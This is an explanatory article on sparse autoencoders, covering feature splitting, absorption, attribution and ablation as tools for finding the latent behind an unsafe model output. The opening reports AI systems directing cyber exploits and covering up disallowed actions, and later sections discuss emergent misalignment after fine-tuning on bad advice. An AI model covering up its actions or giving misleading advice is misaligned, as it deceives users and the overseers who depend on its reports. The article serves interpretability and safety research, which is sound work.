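# Feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders, and the search for the latent that causes an unsafe output

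## What does it mean to look for the latent behind an unsafe output?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, as a short list of active units called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a bug in a piece of code, so they appeal to people who have to explain why a model did what it did, and demand for such explanations is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the situation at the AI company Anthropic: AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and inquiries into such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

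Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The model usually warns of bleeding, but occasionally it says just as confidently that the combination is fine. An investigator wants to know what inside the model made the misleading answer likely. The model may simply have failed to recall the bleeding risk, but it may also have represented some quantity that stands for "this advice is misleading", and that quantity may have shaped the reply. A variable is a quantity that the model represents and uses, and the investigator is looking for the variable responsible for the misleading answer.

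Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ran a very similar search at OpenAI, described in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their model had been fine-tuned (trained further) on inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They sampled its answers until they had 35 pairs, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and looked for latents that pushed the model towards the misaligned answer over the acceptable one.

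### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of often thousands of numbers that later layers use and add to. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a variable corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the variable is present, and a dot product measures this distance. An investigator who knew the direction for "this advice is misleading" could easily measure how strongly that variable is present, but finding the direction is difficult.

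For years, most researchers thought single neurons, the hidden units of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, were a poor place to look, even though they are the obvious one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons: one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more variables than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, supported the case against neurons by comparing them with latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, and randomly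 chosen neurons were harder to interpret than randomly chosen latents.

Researchers now dispute the view that neurons are unreadable, which once made sparse autoencoders look unavoidable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's activations instead of what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already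 Clean'*. The supposed unreadability of neurons is therefore no longer enough to show that sparse autoencoders are necessary, though they remain a common tool for finding the latent behind an unsafe output.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let $x$ be the model's activation at one token. A sparse autoencoder with $F$ latents first computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

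Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder weights and bias of latent $i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that a latent either fires with some positive strength or stays silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which is what the latent contributes when it fires. The encoder, which determines when the latent fires, is learned separately, so a latent can have an excellent decoder direction and still fail to fire where it should.

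Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms, which Templeton and colleagues write as:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

The squared term penalises the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and is scaled by $\lambda$. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from making this penalty almost zero by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder. The full set of latents is called the autoencoder's dictionary.

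Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was left unexplained, and if the cause of an unsafe output is in that reconstruction error, no latent represents it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) add the reconstruction error back whenever they run a model through an autoencoder, so the model's output changes only when they change a latent.

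Neither term of the loss rewards a match between latents and the variables the language model uses. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and researchers hope that this sparsity will lead to latents that match those variables. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both variables and latents. Chanin and colleagues keep the two apart, which matters here because a latent is part of a second network trained to describe the language model, not part of the language model itself.

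### Ablation, steering and attribution

Suppose a latent whose top examples all look like bad advice fires while the model writes about the blood thinner. This is weak evidence that the latent caused the answer, because it might respond to the topic of bad advice without affecting what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn about latents for deception, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. To find out whether the latent affects the answer, the investigator has to intervene on it or estimate what an intervention would do.

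Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and runs the model again. If the misleading answer becomes less probable, the latent was contributing to it on this prompt. Because ablation reruns the model with the changed activation, it captures the whole effect of the change, including any nonlinear effects.

Steering adds a positive or negative multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. Investigators use it to find out what the direction can do, even where the latent never fired. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. A latent that makes a good model give misleading advice under steering is therefore a candidate for the cause of the bad answer about ibuprofen, but the experiment does not show that the latent was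 active when the model gave that answer.

Attribution estimates the effect of ablation without performing it. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the misleading answer minus that of the sound one. Zeroing latent $i$ removes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation. If $m$ changes roughly in a straight line over that distance, then

$$m(x) - m(x - f_i d_i) \approx f_i(x)\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i)$$

and the right-hand side is the attribution of latent $i$: its activation, times the rate at which $m$ rises along its decoder direction. For ablation to the average, the latent's activation minus its average takes the place of $f_i(x)$. One backward pass through the model yields the gradient $\nabla_x m$, and with it the attributions of every latent in the dictionary.

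In this invented example, the three measures rank latents differently. A latent for commas fires at 20, but $m$ does not change along its direction, so its attribution is 0. A latent for bad advice fires at 4 with a gradient of 0.3, so its attribution is 1.2. A latent for outrage has a gradient of 2 but does not fire, so its attribution is also 0, although steering with it might push the model strongly towards the misleading answer. Ranking by activity puts the comma latent first, ranking by gradient puts the outrage latent first, and ranking by attribution puts the bad-advice latent first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction between gradients, which find latents that could produce an answer, and attribution, which estimates which ones did.

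Their own formula differs in a detail that is easy to overlook. They leave out the encoder and project the activation $a_t$ at token $t$ straight onto the decoder direction:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. The minus sign is there because the loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. On this version a latent can score highly at a token where it does not fire, as long as the activation extends along its direction.

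Both formulas are first-order approximations, so they become inaccurate when the gradient changes between the latent's actual value and its baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a gradient taken on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The estimated effect is near zero there because a small step changes almost nothing, but fully ablating the latent might move the model off the plateau. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8, which is high enough to use attribution to pick candidate latents, but not to draw conclusions about a single one.

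Scoring latents by activity alone takes even less compute, but can be a very poor guide to their effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento). The latents for his team, the Lakers, and for California were among the five with the largest ablation effects, but ranked only 70th and 97th by activity. Three of the ten most active latents were among the top ten by ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and larger comparisons are needed to determine which score works best on unsafe behaviour.

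### Why investigators shortlist

Dictionaries in current use range from about 16,000 latents, in the smallest one Chanin and colleagues took from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, to tens of millions. Ablation needs a separate forward pass for every active latent at every token. With 300 active latents per token and a prompt of 100 tokens, explaining one answer takes 30,000 passes. Steering takes more computation because the investigator has to sample whole answers and grade them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had 2.1 million latents and 44 test prompts. Sampling one answer for each latent on each prompt would have produced more than 92 million answers to grade.

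So investigators rank first and test afterwards. The simplest way is top-k selection:

1. Score every latent separately, by activity, attribution or some other measure.
2. Sort the latents by score.
3. Keep the k highest and discard the rest.

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much each one's average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered with each of the top 1,000, and selected the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution between bad and good answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the researchers read the explanations of the 200 latents with the highest and lowest scores, found that most had nothing to do with alignment, and chose around 30 per model by hand for steering.

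Greedy selection scores sets instead of single latents. It comes in two forms.

- **Forward addition** starts with an empty set. At each step the investigator tries every remaining candidate alongside the latents already chosen, adds the one that improves the result most, and stops when the set is large enough or the gain becomes negligible.
- **Backward pruning** starts with all the candidates. At each step the investigator drops the latent whose removal does the least damage, and stops when any further removal would cost too much.

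Greedy selection scores a latent by what it adds to the others, which top-k selection cannot do, but it takes many evaluations. Choosing 10 latents by forward addition takes about 10,000 evaluations from a shortlist of 1,000 and about 20 million from a dictionary of 2 million. Pruning the shortlist of 1,000 down to 10 takes about 500,000. In practice, a greedy search therefore also tends to start from a ranked shortlist, and it cannot select a latent that the ranking left out.

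### One variable, one latent

The search is simplest if the variable "this advice is misleading" corresponds to exactly one latent, which fires whenever the variable is present and at no other time. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking chosen latents during fine-tuning, gives the usual reason for treating each latent as meaningful by itself, which is that the decoder's output is a sum of directions. This inference is natural but not strict, because the sum can equal the activation exactly even if its terms divide the activation in ways that the model does not.

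If a single latent caused an unsafe output, an investigator could label it, monitor it and suppress it. Wang and colleagues came close to doing all three with a latent they named "toxic persona", which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though their misalignment test still gave a score of 0%. Subtracting its direction suppressed the misbehaviour. But the same study ended with ten latents, several of them variants of sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. The researchers had to use a latent for sarcasm and satire to increase those, so the toxic persona latent may not be enough for investigating misleading advice.

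The label is also less reliable than it looks. People usually name a latent after the texts on which it fires most strongly, but those texts don't show where it should have fired and didn't. Templeton and colleagues could check that their latents fired on the right subject, but had more difficulty measuring how reliably they fired whenever the subject came up. An alarm for misleading advice depends on that reliability. Chanin and colleagues raise the same worry about latents meant to track bias or deception, and they describe two ways a latent can fail to match a variable. In splitting, one variable is spread over several latents. In absorption, a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the texts where the general one should fire.

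## How does one variable end up spread over several latents?

Researchers at Anthropic first described splitting in 2023, after training sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same small language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts the standard example. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Since the language model was the same, the difference came from the autoencoder.

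*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split formally. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad latent fires and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrow ones, then in a split $\theta \approx \bigcup_j \theta_j$ and any two narrow sets have almost no overlap. This definition fits base64 well, but it leaves out other ways a variable can end up in several latents.

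### Why training produces splits

The sparsity penalty can cause one variable to be spread over several latents. Suppose the model represents "this advice is misleading" along a direction $p$, and adds $c_1$ when the advice is medical or $c_2$ when it is financial, where $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. On a misleading medical answer, the activation is $p + c_1$. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction uses two latents to reconstruct it, and the sparsity penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor $\lambda$). A single latent with the direction $p + c_1$ reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If all misleading advice is either medical or financial, the loss is lowest with one latent for each kind and none for misleading advice in general. A dictionary with room for only one latent would learn a direction close to $p$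 and leave most of the difference between the two kinds in the reconstruction error.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that at an optimum of the standard loss, no latent fires only while another is active. A latent for "base64" therefore cannot coexist with one for "digits in base64" that fires only alongside it. Widening the dictionary refines the categories further, until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The proof concerns an idealised autoencoder without the limits of a trained encoder. Still, an investigator who finds no latent for misleading advice in general can't conclude that the model doesn't represent that variable, because training would tend to remove such a latent anyway.

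### Subtypes, contexts and shared signals

In the example above, the latents divide the variable by subtype. Each latent represents the general variable plus something specific to its subtype, so their decoder directions are similar but not identical. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$ it is 0.5, and it rises as the shared part $p$ grows.

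Latents can also have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this sharding and reports a clear case in a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "his" and "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, and only 7 times together. If two latents have identical directions and never fire together, merging them does not reduce the loss. The merged latent would fire wherever either of them did, and just as strongly, so the reconstruction and the penalty would stay the same. Zhang and Wang suggest that training objectives that penalise unused latents may even encourage sharding.

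Finally, several latents can fire on the same token and each supply part of the signal. If the variable has strength 4, two latents with the same direction can fire at 2 each, and the penalty is still 4. In autoencoders that cap the number of active latents, however, the duplicate takes up one of the limited places. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such redundancy to training that handles each input separately, so nothing forces the same concept into the same latent every time.

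The effect of ablating one latent depends on how the variable is spread. If the latents divide it by subtype or context, the ablation removes the whole variable on some texts and leaves it intact on others, but if each latent carries part of the signal, the ablation removes part of the variable on every text.

No single measure of similarity finds all three forms. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions yet never fire together, or orthogonal directions yet always fire together, even when the reconstruction is perfect. They also show that comparing two latents' effects input by input gives a similarity of zero, to a first approximation, if the latents never fire on the same input. Two such halves of one variable would therefore look causally unrelated, even though each has the same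 effect when it fires.

### Counting splits with a probe

Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a token because its correct value is known, which let them count splits without reading thousands of latents. In one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L".

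Their test uses a k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that sees only k latents. It works as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression on all the latents to recognise tokens that start with L, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
2. Keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train an ordinary classifier on those alone.
3. Compute its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that do start with L) and recall (the share of L tokens that it flags).
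4. Raise k by one and repeat. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count the added latent as part of a split.

For L, the F1 score jumped when k went from 1 to 2, because a classifier with only the lowercase latent misses the uppercase tokens. For N, the score hardly changed. The researchers chose the threshold for counting a split after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, they counted more splits per letter at lower L0, which is consistent with the penalty argument.

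This test can miss a latent that covers only a small share of cases. Suppose one latent fires on a share $r$ of the L tokens and on no other tokens. Its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, and adding a second latent that covers the rest raises the score to 1, a gain of $(1-r)/(1+r)$. That gain exceeds 0.03 only if $r$ is below about 0.94, so a latent responsible for the last 5% of cases would not count. Uppercase letters are common enough that this doesn't matter much. But an unsafe output may be rare, and the latent behind it could easily cover only a small part of a broader variable. The test can also barely detect latents that share a signal, since a second latent that fires on the same tokens adds almost nothing to the classifier.

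### Redundant decoder directions

Zhang and Wang looked for splits without choosing a variable in advance. They took pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and checked where each latent fired. For comparison, they matched such pairs with others from the same dictionary that fire about as often but have a similarity below 0.3.

| Where the two latents fire | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
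|---|---|---|
| Largely separate positions | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| One latent's positions largely within the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Largely the same positions | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Similar directions don't imply any one form of splitting. Among pairs of latents with similar directions, about three in ten are near-duplicates, and about one in five fire separately, as sharded latents would. Some of the nested pairs could be parents and children, but to tell, we would need to know what the latents represent as well as where they fire.

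Firing separately is also weak evidence of a split by itself, because most unrelated latents fire separately too. Zhang and Wang therefore had a language model read example texts for the pairs that fired separately, without telling it which were controls. Among pairs with similar directions, it consistently recognised two subclasses of a common category, such as "they" and "he/she", in 15.8% and could not reach a judgement on about half. In a smaller matched comparison, the rates were 13.3% for similar directions and 3.3% for dissimilar ones. Splits of this kind do exist, but the 21.5% figure doesn't measure how common they are.

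The same study found that redundancy is concentrated among the latents that matter most to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its share of all latent activation on a token, averaged over tokens. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many near-parallel partners per latent as the average active latent, and this ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of autoencoders.

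The difference between encoders and decoders may partly explain why one variable ends up spread over several latents. Latents with the same encoder fire together, so merging them can lower the sparsity penalty, but latents that share only a decoder direction can coexist without adding to the penalty. Redundant pairs among the most dominant latents have less similar encoders than redundant pairs elsewhere (0.43 against 0.66), which is consistent with training dividing heavily used directions by context. This isn't proof, because the study did not change the training to see whether the redundancy disappeared. Still, an investigator who starts with the most active latents is looking at the ones most likely to have a redundant partner.

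### What changes in a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether a larger dictionary only divides the latents of a smaller one or also adds something new. Their method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. They call a latent novel if the error falls, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the latent, called a reconstruction latent, should replace an existing one. Because testing every combination would take too long, they sorted latents into the two groups by their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small.

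Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half that size. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". A variable like this would stay in the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, where no search of the latents can find it.

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, so they combined variables as well as dividing them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active each time. If there are instead nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active. Blue is then spread over three latents, such as "blue square", each of which also represents a shape.

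They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first to take such combinations apart. This meta-autoencoder described 49,152 directions with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in ordinary dictionaries of similar size. However, the breakdown explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the model doesn't necessarily compute a direction as a sum just because it can be written as one. The experiment shows that the latents of a large dictionary can be broken down further, but not that the meta-latents are variables the model uses.

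Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute the idea that dictionaries simply become finer as they grow. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. They also followed a latent for inputs beginning with "a". It fired on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in the dictionary of 512 latents, but its counterpart in the dictionary of 2,048 fired on only 24% of them, and a new latent covered most of the rest. In still larger dictionaries, the general latent's firing rate on these inputs rose again.

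The smaller dictionaries in this experiment could use 32 latents per input, and the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 for every dictionary, the dip disappeared, so they attribute splitting mainly to sparsity limits that are too tight. This seems to contradict Dorrell, but the two theories assume different penalties. In Dorrell's loss, all activity adds to the penalty, whereas in theirs an extra latent adds no penalty until the limit is reached. Their results are encouraging for large dictionaries with enough active latents, but they come from embedding models, and the study did not test whether any latent affects what a model writes.

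### Two training runs on the same data

The latents an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights, as well as on dictionary size and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both encoders and decoders agreed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched latents had good explanations, so a convincing label doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

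*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while only about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The criterion for a match is looser, since it compares only decoder directions, and latents with matching directions may fire on different texts. The models and dictionary sizes also differ, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

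Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents damaged the model's next-word predictions much less on average than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space. So in many cases the runs may be dividing the same information differently. That is reassuring for ordinary text, but an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a latent behind a rare unsafe answer.

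Chanin and colleagues counted more splits at lower L0 (fewer active latents per token), but agreement between runs falls as L0 rises. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable latents fell from about 64% with 64 active latents per token to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. An investigator who raises L0 to avoid splits may therefore get latents that another run would not reproduce.

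It is therefore hard to call any latent *the* variable for misleading advice. A different dictionary size might split the latent or combine it with something else, and a different seed might not produce it at all. Agreement across runs is useful evidence but not proof, because the same loss can produce the same artificial split every time. An investigator can defend the narrower claim that, in this dictionary, the latent carries some of the variable on the texts examined.

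### Defect or choice of detail?

Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem. Both L latents are easy to find, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the task. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the purpose. On this view, a dictionary is not wrong just because it leaves out finer distinctions.

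Others see feature splitting as a defect. Jin and colleagues describe it as breaking coherent concepts into fragments. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No general punctuation latent remains, although punctuation in general may be the variable that drives the model's behaviour.

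Whether splitting helps or hurts a causal search depends on how later layers use the variable. If they respond the same way to misleading medical and misleading financial advice, the cause is the general variable, and a dictionary that has only the two subtypes hides it. If they respond differently, the split helps, because a single latent would have mixed two causes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles.

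Zhang and Wang ran such a test on their latents for "the" and for possessives. They took 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", on which neither latent fired at the last token. They steered at that token with each latent's decoder direction, using the same strength, and measured the change in the logit for "aim" as the next word (the score that the model converts into a probability). The logit rose by 0.56 on average for one latent and 0.61 for the other, and the two effects varied in much the same way from phrase to phrase. Directions from unrelated control latents had a clearly smaller effect.

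For this word, the two latents are close to interchangeable, and the division between them looks like a product of the dictionary. But the researchers picked the word after an exploratory search, and the latents might differ on other words. Similarly, two latents for misleading medical and financial advice could both make a confident tone more likely, while only one makes the model approve of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. An investigator therefore has to run the test on the unsafe output in question.

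## What is feature absorption, and how common is it?

In absorption, a latent appears to track a general variable but doesn't activate on some texts where that variable is present, and a more specific latent supplies the missing direction instead. Absorption is harder to notice than a split, such as the one between lowercase and uppercase L, because the general latent's top examples don't show these gaps.

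Absorption involves a general variable, called the parent, and a more specific one, called the child, that is present only when the parent is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word *short*", and "this advice is misleading" would be a parent of "this advice denies a real drug interaction". A child's latent that takes over the parent's direction is called an absorbing latent.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

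As with splits, one latent for a combined direction costs less than two separate ones. Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit directions for the parent and the child, both present at strength 1. A dictionary can reproduce the activation $p + c$ exactly in two ways:

| Arrangement | What fires | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | Parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorption | One latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 1 |

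L1 is the sum of the latents' activations, and L0 here is the number of latents active on this one input. Absorption lowers both.

In the earlier example of medical and financial advice, this saving left no general latent at all. Here the parent also occurs without the child, so the dictionary still needs a latent for $p$ alone. The cheapest solution keeps that latent and turns it off whenever the child is present. An encoder can do this with the weights $w = p - c$:

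$$w \cdot p = 1, \qquad w \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The absorbing latent can use the encoder weights $\sqrt{2}\,c$, so it fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on $p + c$ and not at all on $p$. The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so an investigator who inspects only the decoder will not find the exception.

If parent and child occur together on a share $s$ of inputs and the parent occurs alone on a share $t$, the average L1 is $2s + t$ with separate latents and $1.41s + t$ with absorption. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so absorption lowers the loss whenever the child occurs, for any positive weight on the L1 penalty.

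Chanin and colleagues also prove that a dictionary can move towards absorption gradually. They describe the two latents with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$w_1 = p - \delta c, \quad d_1 = p, \qquad w_2 = c, \quad d_2 = c + \delta p$$

On the input $p + c$, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$ for every $\delta$. Their proof ignores the length of the decoder directions, so the penalty on this input is $2 - \delta$, which falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. If the penalty includes that length, as in the loss given earlier from Templeton and colleagues, it is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which decreases throughout, from 2 to about 1.41. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent can reach it.

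### Toy models and partial absorption

A proof that absorption lowers the loss doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does on synthetic data with four variables, each with its own orthogonal direction in a 50-dimensional space. The first variable was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these inputs. When the variables occurred independently, it learned one latent for each, with the correct encoder and decoder directions.

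Then they changed the data so that the second variable occurred only where the first did, still in 5% of inputs. The first latent kept its decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the second variable was present, which was one in five of the first variable's occurrences (5% of inputs out of 25%). The second latent's decoder direction became a combination of both variables' directions. The latents for the two unrelated variables did not change.

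Variables in a real model do not always have the same strength. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent usually became weak where the child was present, and only sometimes went silent. They call this partial absorption:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
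| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it cannot by itself follow changes in the parent's strength. Based on the table, it contributes about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever the child is present, and the parent latent supplies the rest. This fixed contribution is probably near the low end of the parent's range because latents can only add, so the parent latent could not correct a contribution that was too large. Partial absorption can be as bad for an investigator as full absorption, since an alarm that goes off at half the parent latent's usual activation would miss all three cases in which the child is present.

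Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, so absorption was weaker but still there. The same pattern appeared in a batch TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of latents active on average. When one latent represents two features, another latent can be active for a different feature, which improves the reconstruction.

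### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a few examples of words paired with their first letters, followed by a new word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on the model's activations at the word. The probe's weights form a direction, so the probe for S estimates the direction for "starts with S" without using an autoencoder.

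In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 is the obvious match for this direction. It classifies tokens that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe detects its first letter, so the information must be in the activation. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT". Anyone reading its top examples would label it with the word and not think of spelling.

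The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes roughly the same amount of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses that contribution. Their measure was the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They set each latent to zero in turn at the position of "short" and recorded how much the measure fell. It fell by more than 6 for latent 1085 and by well under 0.5 for every other latent.

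This result leaves another explanation open. Latent 1085 stands for the whole word, and the model may need to know which word it is dealing with before it can spell it. In that case the ablation would hurt spelling even if the latent carried nothing of the S direction. The researchers therefore removed the part of the latent's decoder direction $d$ that lies along the probe's unit direction $q$,

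$$d' = d - (d \cdot q)\,q$$

and ablated what remained. The effect disappeared. With a cosine similarity of 0.12, the part they took out makes up only about 1.4% of the squared length of $d$. Almost everything else the latent contributes was still in the ablation, and none of it had a noticeable effect on the first letter. The S direction inside latent 1085 is what the model uses.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a wrong letter. They zeroed the main latent for the true letter and raised the main latent for another letter to its usual level. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the edit succeeded completely on some words and did nothing on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

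### Measuring absorption by ablation

One word in one dictionary says little about how common absorption is, so Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. They compute it for each letter as follows:

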